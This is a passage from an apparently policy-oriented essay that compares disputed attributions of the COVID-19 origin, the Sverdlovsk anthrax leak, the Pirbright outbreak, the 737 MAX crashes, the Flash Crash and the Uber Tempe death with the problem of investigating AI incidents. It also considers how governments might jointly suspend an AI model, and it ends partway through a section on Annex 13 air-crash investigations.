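Unlike any of the nuclear accidents, COVID-19 did serious harm in almost every country while its source remained in dispute. The virus may have passed to people from an animal or escaped from a laboratory. Investigators eventually answered the same question about two smaller outbreaks, anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and foot-and-mouth disease in southern England in 2007. Comparing the three outbreaks helps show how much knowing the source changes what governments do.

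### Two coincidences in Wuhan

The best evidence that COVID-19 came from an animal is the location of the earliest known patients. In the main study, described by the British magazine Prospect in 2023, a team led by the biologist Michael Worobey plotted the homes of 155 early patients and found that they centred on the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. Of the first 41 people in hospital, 27 had direct exposure to the market. Samples from carts, drains and a metal cage in the section where traders sold live wild animals contained the virus. A parallel study of the virus's genome suggested that it had jumped between species at least twice, which a single laboratory accident would not easily explain.

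But no animal at the market tested positive, and an infected person could have brought the virus there. No one has found the virus's immediate ancestor either. *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), a report by a World Health Organization advisory group, discusses a bat virus from Laos that shares 96.8% of SARS-CoV-2's genome. The genome has about 30,000 letters, so the two viruses differ in roughly 950 places. American intelligence analysts expected a direct ancestor to be more than 99% similar, which would mean fewer than 300 differences.

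The case for an accident starts with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collected bat coronaviruses and engineered some of them. Since about 2013, it had held a sample of another close relative of the COVID-19 virus. The virus also has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch of its spike protein that helps it infect human cells. None of its known close relatives has one, and scientists have inserted such sites into coronaviruses since 2006. In 2021, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore called the site a "smoking gun" for engineering, but he later withdrew the remark. More distant coronaviruses have similar sites, and viruses that infect the same animal can exchange genetic material, so the virus could have acquired its site naturally. American agencies have found no direct evidence that the institute had the virus before the pandemic.

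Each explanation involves a coincidence. If the virus came from wildlife, the outbreak happened to begin in a city with a leading centre for research on such viruses, far from the bats most likely to carry them. A leak from the institute would mean that the early cases happened to centre on a market that sold live wild animals. People disagree about how surprising each coincidence is. Prospect points out that most major Chinese cities had laboratories studying coronaviruses, though few probably did as much of this work as the institute. Doctors at first looked for patients with links to the market, which would exaggerate the cluster, but Worobey's team found that patients without such links also lived near the market.

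### Records that both explanations need

The advisory group, known as SAGO, wanted three kinds of evidence from China: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and the farms that supplied them, and health and safety records from the city's laboratories. China has not provided this evidence. It refused requests for laboratory audits and staff interviews and proposed that investigators examine laboratories in other countries instead.

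Supporters of a natural origin need the missing records as much as their opponents do. When SARS, a related disease, broke out again at the end of 2003, Chinese officials tested 18 animals at a market in Guangdong and found the virus in 14. They then found antibodies in animals at a supplier's farm. WHO has received nothing comparable for the farms that supplied the Huanan market. China also waited until 2023 to release some genetic data from samples taken at the Huanan market in January 2020. The data showed which wild species had been present and might have carried the virus, so China had withheld evidence that tended to clear its own laboratories.

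Prospect suggests that Chinese officials may have been embarrassed that they had failed to stop illegal sales of protected animals. If they would have hidden records however the outbreak began, their secrecy is weak evidence for either explanation of its origin.

Like China, the United States withheld evidence. WHO asked it for the data behind its intelligence assessments and did not get them. Germany told WHO that its own report was still in preparation.

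### Split verdicts

In June 2025, SAGO said that the available scientific data best supported an animal origin. It could not confirm or rule out a laboratory accident because it lacked the records needed to assess one. The group found no scientific evidence favouring deliberate manipulation of the virus, and no new evidence for imported frozen food as the source, which is the explanation China's government prefers. WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses "must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025).

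Even this cautious verdict divided the group. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth member did the same and resigned. Inter Press Service (2025) reported wide criticism that the group had found nothing significantly new. In 2026, 23 of the group's 27 original members restated their position in *COVID's origins*, published in Nature. They still thought that most peer-reviewed evidence pointed to an animal source, and still could not say when, where or how the virus had reached people.

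American intelligence agencies have moved towards a laboratory accident, but mostly with low confidence.

| Date | Animal more likely | Laboratory accident more likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council (low confidence) | FBI (moderate) | Three agencies |
| 2023 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low) | CIA and one other |
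| January 2025 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy and CIA (low) | Probably one |

The last row comes from a Council memo that Hart quotes in *The Lab-Leak Memos*. Hart argues for a laboratory origin but reports that the CIA had low confidence in its judgement. The memo is dated three days before Donald Trump returned to office, so the CIA did not change its judgement on his instructions, although it announced the change after he took over. The memo also records that two agencies changed their confidence levels because of new reporting, but censors removed the agencies' names.

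An earlier memo, from October 2023, suggests that the agencies were no longer looking very hard. The most important evidence, according to the memo, would be proof that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative. The Council had "no specific action planned" for the first two gaps on the memo's list.

Newer American statements are firmer, but the public evidence for them is not much better. Al Jazeera's *The White House Reveals New Threads on the Spread of Coronavirus* (2026, in Arabic) reports that in June 2026 the office of the director of national intelligence released documents under a heading in which it blamed American-funded research at the Wuhan institute. Al Jazeera notes that the release did not resolve the disagreement in the agencies' earlier assessments. COVID-19 does not meet the working definition of an unambiguous attribution. It fails on the standard of proof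 because much of the case on each side carries low confidence, and on the audience because the Chinese government rejects both leading explanations.

### Policies that did not wait

On 20 May 2025, five weeks before SAGO reported, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement. In committee, 124 countries had voted for it and 11 had abstained, with none against. The agreement contains no finding on where COVID-19 came from. Under it, governments should reduce the risk of infections passing from animals to people and prevent accidental releases from laboratories, so it makes sense under either explanation.

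In negotiating the WHO pandemic agreement, countries argued hardest about money, vaccines and access to samples of dangerous pathogens. They left the rules on sharing samples to an annex, and nobody can sign the agreement until they have adopted it. The United States had already dropped out. On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered it to leave WHO and stop negotiating. In the order, he criticised WHO's handling of the pandemic, its lack of independence and its fees, but did not mention a laboratory.

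American limits on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, target one suspected cause of COVID-19. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order Trump signed on 5 May, ended federal funding for such work in China and other countries of concern, suspended it in the United States, and called for a new policy within 120 days. The order does not state that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. It comes close when it criticises lax oversight "even after COVID-19 revealed the risk of such practices", but someone who believed in a natural origin could read this as a remark about how much damage a new virus can do.

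The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), promises protection from laboratory accidents "such as those that likely caused COVID-19". Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, was more careful, saying that "many people believe" such research was one of the pandemic's key causes, according to TRT World's *Trump cuts funding for 'gain-of-function' research*. This appeal to public belief was enough for an executive order.

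The new policy took 441 days instead of 120. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, was issued under the first executive order, though some commentators have called it a second one. It prohibits federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to produce any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Neither the policy nor the health department's press release, *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research*, mentions COVID-19 or Wuhan, so the policy's stated reasons would still hold if the virus were proved to have a natural origin.

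Worries about this research also predate the pandemic. The US government stopped funding some of it in 2014, after laboratory accidents and controversial experiments on influenza. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, Biden administration rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump signed his order. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* places the order in a "longstanding bipartisan tradition". Belief in a laboratory leak probably made the restrictions tougher, but some would have come anyway.

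### How much the dispute mattered

Governments acted despite the dispute, but it seems to have affected what they could do together. They jointly adopted measures that suited both explanations, while the measure that made most sense under one explanation came from a single government, the United States. As after Chernobyl, uncertainty about the cause seems to have delayed particular remedies more than agreement in general. The American policy partly answers Soares, who took the failure to ban such research as a bad sign for AI, though a funding rule is far from a global ban. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would need new legislation. In August 2026, a former American health official told Axios, for its article *A convergence of biological risks*, that the number of laboratories doing this kind of research had increased.

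Opinions about the origin of COVID-19 divided along party and national lines. Republicans on a US House committee concluded in December 2024 that a laboratory accident was the likely cause, while the Democrats' report called both a laboratory accident and a natural origin plausible. China's government said in April 2025 that its part of the investigation was finished.

Blame may also have made the cause harder to find. The epidemiologist Ray Yip thought China became less cooperative once it felt humiliated. In April 2020, the United States withdrew funding from a project that connected American researchers with the Wuhan institute.

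SARS is the closest comparison to COVID-19, because it was also caused by a coronavirus that emerged in China, and WHO handled both outbreaks. Scientists linked SARS to market animals within months, and governments agreed on stronger international health rules in 2005, about two years after the outbreak. After COVID-19, governments took more than four years to amend those rules and more than five to adopt the new pandemic agreement. This fits the view that a clear source helps governments agree. But they had begun revising the rules in 1995, and SARS was over within months, before it could do comparable economic damage. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 is better evidence that a clear source may not be enough, because no new treaty followed even though nobody seriously disputed that the epidemic had a natural origin.

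### Sverdlovsk: a map, a wind and an admission

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which was believable because the disease occurs naturally in livestock. American officials suspected Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. They raised the matter with the Soviet Union in 1980, since a weapons laboratory would have violated the treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union kept investigators out, and the KGB took the hospital's records. When Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found it plausible.

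Meselson changed his mind after collecting his own evidence. His team visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and published its findings in Science in 1994. The team started from a list of the dead that the authorities had used to compensate families, then interviewed relatives and survivors to work out where each victim had been during working hours in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away.

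The team then found from weather records that the wind had blown along that line for most of Monday 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, regardless of the wind. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that victims had inhaled the spores.

The bacterium's genome was less informative. Scientists who sequenced it decades later found no sign that anyone had altered it. Investigators cannot tell from a genome which building a natural strain escaped from, or whether an AI system helped someone make a new strain.

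Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional Communist Party chief during the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, admitted in May 1992 that the military had caused it. That September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to suspected biological sites. The visits broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. From 1995, governments negotiated over inspections to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001. American officials thought that inspections would miss cheating and expose commercial and defence secrets, and knowing the source of the Sverdlovsk anthrax did not change their view.

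The admission therefore produced some cooperation but no lasting system of control. It came 13 years after the deaths, when few people were still demanding a response, so the case cannot show what would have happened if proof had come sooner.

### Pirbright: the right site, but which laboratory?

British investigators found their source much faster. On 3 August 2007, officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on a farm in Surrey. Within about a day, they knew that laboratories had kept the strain since the 1960s and that it was not known to be circulating in animals. Two organisations were using it at Pirbright, a few kilometres away: Merial, a private vaccine manufacturer, and the government-funded Institute for Animal Health. The institute was also the international reference laboratory for the disease and had identified the strain, even though it was one of the two possible sources.

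The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that waste water containing live virus had probably leaked from the site's old drains during heavy rain. Lorries had then carried contaminated mud past the farm. Inspectors could not prove which organisation had released the virus. Merial and the institute used almost identical strains, so genetic comparison could not separate them. Merial was the more likely source because it made the virus in batches of thousands of litres, while the institute's experiments used a few millilitres. But the waste from both ran into the same drains, which belonged to the institute. The drains had needed repair for years, and people had argued over who would pay.

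The leaking drains were a cause under the ATSB's but-for test, whichever organisation had let the virus into them, so Britain could act without settling which one it was. The site's owners repaired the drains. An official review found that the agriculture department had a conflict of interest, because it had licensed the laboratories while also being a major customer of the institute. Ministers transferred inspection to the Health and Safety Executive, and nobody was prosecuted.

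Other countries also acted before they had an explanation. The European Union banned exports of British livestock and fresh meat within days, because the disease was present and rules for that situation already existed.

### What AI investigators could take from these cases

The Sverdlovsk inquiry succeeded because the Soviet state, although it could seize hospital files, did not control the evidence of where people had been and which way the wind had blown. For an AI incident, the nearest equivalents to evidence outside the state's control are the victim's logs and the records of network companies and cloud providers. These seldom show why a model acted as it did. The developer may soon delete the records that would show this, so a duty to preserve them would have to exist before the disaster.

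The case of the Chinese records also shows why a government should be careful about treating a refusal to give access as an admission of guilt. An AI company might refuse because its model caused the harm, but it might also want to protect trade secrets or customers' data, or to hide an embarrassing security failure unrelated to the incident. If refusal itself carried a penalty, regulators would not need to guess why the company refused.

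Experts often have a stake in the answer because few people understand the technology and most of them work in the field. Peter Daszak, whose organisation had passed American research money to the Wuhan institute, served on the first WHO team that investigated the origin. In May 2026, the CIA officer James Erdman testified to the Senate that Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious disease official, had steered intelligence agencies towards scientists with conflicts of interest. *Reporting Blackout on CIA Whistleblower Underlines Why I Don’t Trust Legacy Media* quotes the testimony approvingly, but the claim remains one official's allegation. Many people who can interpret an advanced AI model likewise work for its developer, own shares in it or depend on it for access, while experts at rival companies may gain from a harsh finding. The Pirbright case suggests that conflicted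 experts can still be useful when others can check their results. Pirbright reported evidence against its own site, and separate inspectors examined the drains.

Early overconfidence did harm on both sides of the COVID-19 dispute. In March 2020, an influential paper in Nature Medicine argued that the virus was not a laboratory construct and dismissed laboratory scenarios as implausible. A year later, the first WHO team called a leak "extremely unlikely" after a visit during which, according to SAGO, the team did not physically inspect the laboratories. On the other side, the American secretary of state Mike Pompeo claimed to have extensive evidence that the virus was human-made but never produced it. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) now uses the Nature Medicine paper to argue that officials misled the public. People who accept that argument have little reason to trust SAGO's more careful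 conclusion.

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 has already entered the debate about AI. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), an opinion piece by Joe Borelli, treats it as settled that risky research caused the pandemic and uses this to argue for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Readers who think the virus came from an animal may reject both the comparison and the proposal, although the case for reporting AI incidents does not depend on how the pandemic began.

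## Aircraft, cars and markets: failures traced to automated systems

The inquiries in Wuhan and Sverdlovsk tried to establish where a pathogen had come from. When an automated system fails, investigators usually know which machine was involved but disagree about whether the machine or a person was at fault. An AI disaster would probably lead to the same disagreement. After two crashes of a new Boeing airliner, and after a sudden plunge in American share prices, regulators had to act before the question of fault was settled. That question can be hard to settle at all, as it was after a death involving a self-driving car in Arizona.

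### One bad sensor

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them farther forward, which made the nose tend to rise when it was already high. A wing that meets the air at too steep an angle stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

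The plane had two sensors near the nose that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If that sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with a switch, but MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a steep angle. AVweb's *Lion Air* adds that pilots had inadequate documentation.

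On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly triggered the MCAS flight-control software until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A repair workshop had miscalibrated the sensor, and the airline's mechanics missed the error when they installed it. The crew of the plane's previous flight had faced the same fault and survived by switching off the motor that tilts the tail, but they did not fully report what happened. In a statement that November, Boeing drew attention to the maintenance and to the earlier crew's success. Although better software would have prevented the crash, it was also reasonable to conclude that better mechanics or pilots would have prevented it.

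On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to warn pilots that a false sensor reading could push the nose down and to tell them how to respond. Neither it nor any other country's regulator grounded the aircraft. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, according to a document that a congressional committee published a year later. The FAA therefore understood much of the danger after one crash, but it relied on pilots to manage the problem until Boeing had a repair ready.

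### Three days of groundings

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators grounded the model almost everywhere within three days.

| Date | Who acted | Evidence they cited |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China (Indonesia followed the same day) | Both planes were new and had crashed soon after take-off |
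| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union, among others | Mostly precaution: Britain lacked data from the flight recorders, and the EU could not exclude similar causes |
| 13 March | Canada | Satellite tracking that showed possible but unproven similarities between the flights |
| 13 March, hours later | United States | Sharper satellite data, and wreckage that showed how the plane was configured just after take-off |

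None of these regulators claimed to know why the planes had crashed, and nobody had yet read the Ethiopian flight recorders. The FAA's acting head cited only "the possibility of a shared cause" in the American order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). That falls well short of the working definition of an unambiguous attribution. The response was still coordinated, since dozens of governments suspended the same product at around the same time.

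The United States, which had the most to lose because Boeing is American, was the last to ground the 737 Max 8. Until the day of the grounding, the FAA maintained that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe, according to The Sentinel-Record's *US, Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* (2019). Daniel Elwell, the agency's acting head, said the first satellite data had been too rough to justify a grounding. WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reports that Boeing and the tracking company Aireon then refined the data.

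If a government asks for evidence and changes its position when the evidence arrives, its doubt was probably not a pretext. But the FAA was also under heavy pressure, which might have led it to ground the 737 Max even without the new data. MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets in the US* counted more than 40 countries that had already acted, and AIN (2019) reported that three US airlines were the last still flying the plane.

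### Why the second crash counted for so much

A rough calculation shows why regulators could reasonably treat two crashes so differently from one. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound airliner has one fatal crash in 3 million flights (rate r₀) and a badly flawed one has one in 250,000 (rate r₁). If a fleet has n crashes in T flights, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a flaw by

(r₁/r₀)ⁿ × e^(−(r₁ − r₀)T).

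Each crash multiplies the odds by 12, and the second term gives the design some credit for every flight. If regulators start by thinking that a flaw is 5% likely, then:

- after one crash in 250,000 flights, the probability is about 20%;
- after two crashes in 500,000 flights, it is about 55%;
- if the two flight paths also match, and unrelated crashes would match only one time in ten, it is about 92%.

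On these invented figures, China acted at slightly better than even odds, while Canada and the United States waited for evidence that the flight paths matched. By the last stage, regulators could be confident that something was wrong with this type of plane without knowing what it was. They did not need to identify the problem before grounding the plane, because grounding protects passengers from any design flaw.

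Grounding the planes also seemed less harmful than a third crash. Airlines had fewer than 400 of them and could fly other aircraft, and the FAA promised to lift its order once the emergency was over. It did not do so until November 2020, and the delay cost Boeing billions of dollars.

The pattern that governments relied on in place of proof emerged only after a second crash. If investigators had convincingly shown in November 2018 that the design was unsafe, regulators might have grounded the MAX then, and the passengers and crew of Flight 302 would have lived. The case therefore gives some support to the view that clear attribution matters, even though governments acted without it.

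### Final reports that disagreed

Indonesian investigators published their final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019, more than seven months after the groundings. According to Bellamy (2019), the 322-page report made 89 findings and named no single cause. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) counts nine contributing factors and describes Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have happened without the other factors.

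Ethiopian investigators did not publish their report until December 2022. They blamed nose-down commands that the pilots had not given, and considered the plane unrecoverable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part because Boeing is American, agreed that the commands had played a part but thought the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. According to Airways, it said the crew's failure to reduce thrust had played a significant role. The Ethiopian and American investigators also disagreed about whether a bird had hit the sensor, which nobody ever found. After the Ethiopians left the American comments out of their report, NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

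Each side had something to protect, since the Ethiopian government owned the airline and the NTSB was investigating a major American exporter. French investigators had little reason to shield Boeing, Airbus's main rival, but Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that they and the NTSB both believed the Ethiopians had ignored or suppressed information from the flight recorders. It also reports that people had long accepted that design and certification mistakes created the conditions for the disaster. The dispute was about what else had contributed.

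The dispute made little difference to the remedy, because Boeing's repairs addressed both explanations. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported that by October 2019 the company was changing how the sensors supplied information and improving pilots' manuals and training. The NTSB (2019) had also asked the FAA to reconsider what designers assume about pilots who face several alarms at once. If a safety assessment depends on pilots responding correctly, their predictable mistakes are also design flaws.

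### A plunge with six explanations

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. A few shares briefly sold for a penny. Two regulators had to explain the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date).

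Twelve days after the plunge, CFTC and SEC staff published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which lists six working hypotheses. Among them are that selling spread from futures to shares, that buyers withdrew, and that exchanges slowed trade under different rules. The staff found no sign of hackers, terrorists or a "fat finger" error, in which someone types the wrong number, but could not completely rule them out. They had already noticed one trader who sold futures throughout the plunge, although traders had made sales of similar size before.

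The SEC acted before the flash crash had been explained. On 10 June, it announced that exchanges would have to pause trading for five minutes in any share in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes (SEC, 2010). City AM's *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears* described the plunge that prompted the rule as "still-unexplained". The rule was a trial, due to end in December, and in September the SEC extended the pauses to about 1,000 large companies (SEC, 2010).

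The joint staff report, dated 30 September, came out on 1 October, and the trader from the preliminary findings was central to it. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the trader as Waddell & Reed, an investment firm in Kansas, which had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts. The program was designed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Selling all the contracts at that rate required a total volume of about 833,000 contracts (75,000 ÷ 0.09). When worried traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, the volume rose and the program sold faster. The report contained no policy recommendations (Rooney (2010), *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*). Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), *Crash Cart*).

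In April 2015, the US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash. CFTC (2015) alleged that he used software to place large sell orders he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing, and that these orders put close to $200 million of downward pressure on prices in the hours before the plunge. According to HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015), the CFTC's head of enforcement called him "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance between buyers and sellers that was one of several conditions for the crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, so no trial tested the claim that he contributed to the crash.

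He had allegedly used the software on more than 400 trading days. Neither his orders nor a large automated sale usually caused a crash, but either could have been a but-for cause on a day when buyers were already scarce. After nearly five years of investigation, regulators had a longer list of contributing causes and no agreed way to rank them.

### Remedies that do not depend on the cause

The SEC could act in June because a pause would help under most of the explanations.

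| Possible cause | Remedy aimed at that cause | Would a pause help? |
|---|---|---|
| A large automated sale | Limits on how fast such programs can sell | Yes, buyers get time to return |
| Spoofing | Surveillance and prosecution | For a while, but the trader can start again |
| A mistyped order | Checks on the size of orders | Yes, someone may notice and cancel it |
| Falling prices that set off automatic sell orders | Restrictions on those orders | Yes, it interrupts the chain |

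Suppose H is the future harm at stake, pᵢ is the probability that cause *i* is the right one, and eᵢ is the fraction of the harm a remedy would prevent if it is. The expected benefit of the remedy is H × Σ pᵢeᵢ. If the remedy works equally well against every cause, each eᵢ equals the same number e, and the benefit is H × e because the probabilities add up to 1. In that case, better attribution would change the probabilities but not the benefit, so it would not change the decision.

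If a targeted remedy prevents 90% of the harm when one suspected cause is right and none otherwise, its expected benefit is 0.9 × p × H, where p is the probability that the suspected cause is right and H is the total harm. A general remedy that prevents 60% of the harm whatever the cause is better when p is below two-thirds (0.6 ÷ 0.9). This explains why governments could agree on early warning after Chernobyl before experts understood the reactor's control rods.

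The regulators also had direct evidence, though from only one event, that pauses could work. During the Flash Crash, the exchange that traded the futures automatically stopped trading in them for five seconds, and the price then rebounded. But according to the preliminary findings, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, which may have sent orders to other exchanges and made prices fall further. The SEC therefore required every exchange to pause at the same time. All of the exchanges were under American regulators, so the case shows little about whether separate governments would agree to a joint pause.

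A general remedy can also leave the culprit free to continue. If the CFTC's allegations are right, Sarao kept manipulating the market for nearly five years after the Flash Crash. The trading pauses limited the damage a plunge could do, but regulators still needed attribution to stop him.

### The probable cause in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's records to reconstruct the last few seconds before impact:

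- At 5.6 seconds, the system detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next four seconds, it switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not correctly predict her path.
- At 1.2 seconds, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second in such cases, in case of a false alarm.
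- At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually.
- At 0.02 seconds, the operator turned the wheel.

The operator had looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's built-in tablet, but her account did not match the tablet's log, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

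Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, because that system's radar could interfere with Uber's own. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17. Volvo stood to benefit from that result and assumed perfect sensors, but an independent track test also found that the system would avoid the collision or greatly reduce the speed of impact.

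The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, followed by the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB covered the software's errors and the disabled brakes in its findings, not in its statement of probable cause.

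This ranking is open to question. The NTSB wrote that people are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures, and Visual Expert found it surprising that the board still put the operator first. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the operator and the system "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's safety culture, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*. Either an attentive operator or working emergency brakes would probably have prevented the death, so both failures pass a but-for test. Ranking one above the other is a judgement about what operators and companies ought to do.

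Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. To do that, he needed to know only whose car it was. Uber resumed testing that December, after it had begun correcting the software, restored Volvo's automatic braking, put a second employee in each car and started monitoring operators by camera. The NTSB adopted its statement of probable cause eleven months after testing resumed. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

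### Grounding an AI model

The Boeing case suggests that many governments will act together without proof if a pattern of failures points to one product and they can suspend it cheaply and reversibly. Both conditions are harder to meet for AI models than for aircraft.

A pattern of failures can help with attribution only if someone notices it. Every crashed airliner has a known type, and satellites had tracked both MAX flights independently of Boeing. One AI model, however, may run inside thousands of products under other names, so a bank and a hospital could suffer the same failure without either learning that they used the same model. The developer may also have replaced the version before the second incident. Even when two incidents look alike, the common factor may be an attacker's technique or a shared piece of software rather than the model. On the other hand, a widely used model could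 produce enough similar failures in a day to reveal a pattern, whereas the pattern in the MAX crashes took more than four months to emerge.

A model that runs on its developer's servers could be suspended faster than any aircraft could be grounded, because the developer can switch it off for everyone. But every product that depends on the model, including those that hospitals and power companies rely on, would then stop working or need a substitute. Going back to an earlier version would be less disruptive, if that version does not have the same fault. If the weights are public, no order can shut down every copy, and the people most likely to ignore a ban include those most likely to misuse the model.

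In 2019, a country could protect everyone beneath its airspace by closing it to the MAX, whatever the United States decided. Blocking a dangerous AI model would protect a country less, because an agent running abroad could still attack its banks over the internet. Governments would therefore depend more on one another's cooperation than they did with the MAX, and the country that hosted the developer would have more power to prevent an effective response.

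Governments would also find it harder to know when to lift a suspension of an AI model. Engineers could specify what Boeing had to change and test whether the change worked, but AI developers often cannot explain why a model misbehaved. A government that expects a temporary suspension to last indefinitely, while a rival keeps its own models running, has a strong reason not to begin one. It could limit the harm from a suspension in advance by requiring essential services to keep a tested alternative ready, and by agreeing with other governments on the evidence needed to lift a suspension.

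## Who investigates, and whose finding other governments accept

To suspend a model together, governments would need an investigator they all trusted. The developer's home government can easily dismiss a finding if its own experts had no part in the inquiry. Governments have faced this problem before, after air crashes, in nuclear safety and after chemical attacks, and they set different rules on who may see the evidence and whether investigators may name a culprit.

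### Air crashes and Annex 13

Under Annex 13 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of modern international air travel, the country where an aircraft crashed leads the investigation, though it can hand the work to another country. The country that registered the aircraft and the countries where its designer, manufacturer and airline are based may each send a representative. Representatives can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence and join the discussion of causes. They can also bring advisers from the companies, which is how Boeing's engineers come to work on inquiries into Boeing's aircraft. A country whose citizens died can send an expert with narrower rights.

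The lead country must send the others a draft of its final report. If they object, it must either change the text or attach their comments if they wish. So the countries most likely to dispute a finding have already seen the flight data, and any remaining disagreement tends to be about what the data mean, as it largely was between American and Ethiopian investigators over the 737 MAX. That dispute also exposed a weakness in the procedure, because nobody could make Ethiopia attach the American comments.

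Annex 13 limits investigators to preventing future accidents and forbids them to apportion blame or liability. This gives a mechanic who fears prison less reason to keep quiet, and a manufacturer that expects a lawsuit less reason to withhold documents. Governments also find it easier to accept a finding when doing so does not mean admitting fault. Safety investigations are not fully separate from legal proceedings, since courts can sometimes obtain cockpit recordings and prosecutors often run their own inquiries at the same time.

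Annex 13, the international standard for investigating air accidents, works less well when the cause is a crime. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine passed the investigation to the Netherlands. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2015 that a Russian-made Buk missile had hit the plane, and narrowed the launch site to an area of 320 square kilometres. In keeping with Annex 13, it did not identify who had fired the missile. Russia rejected the findings, although its representative had taken part in the investigation.

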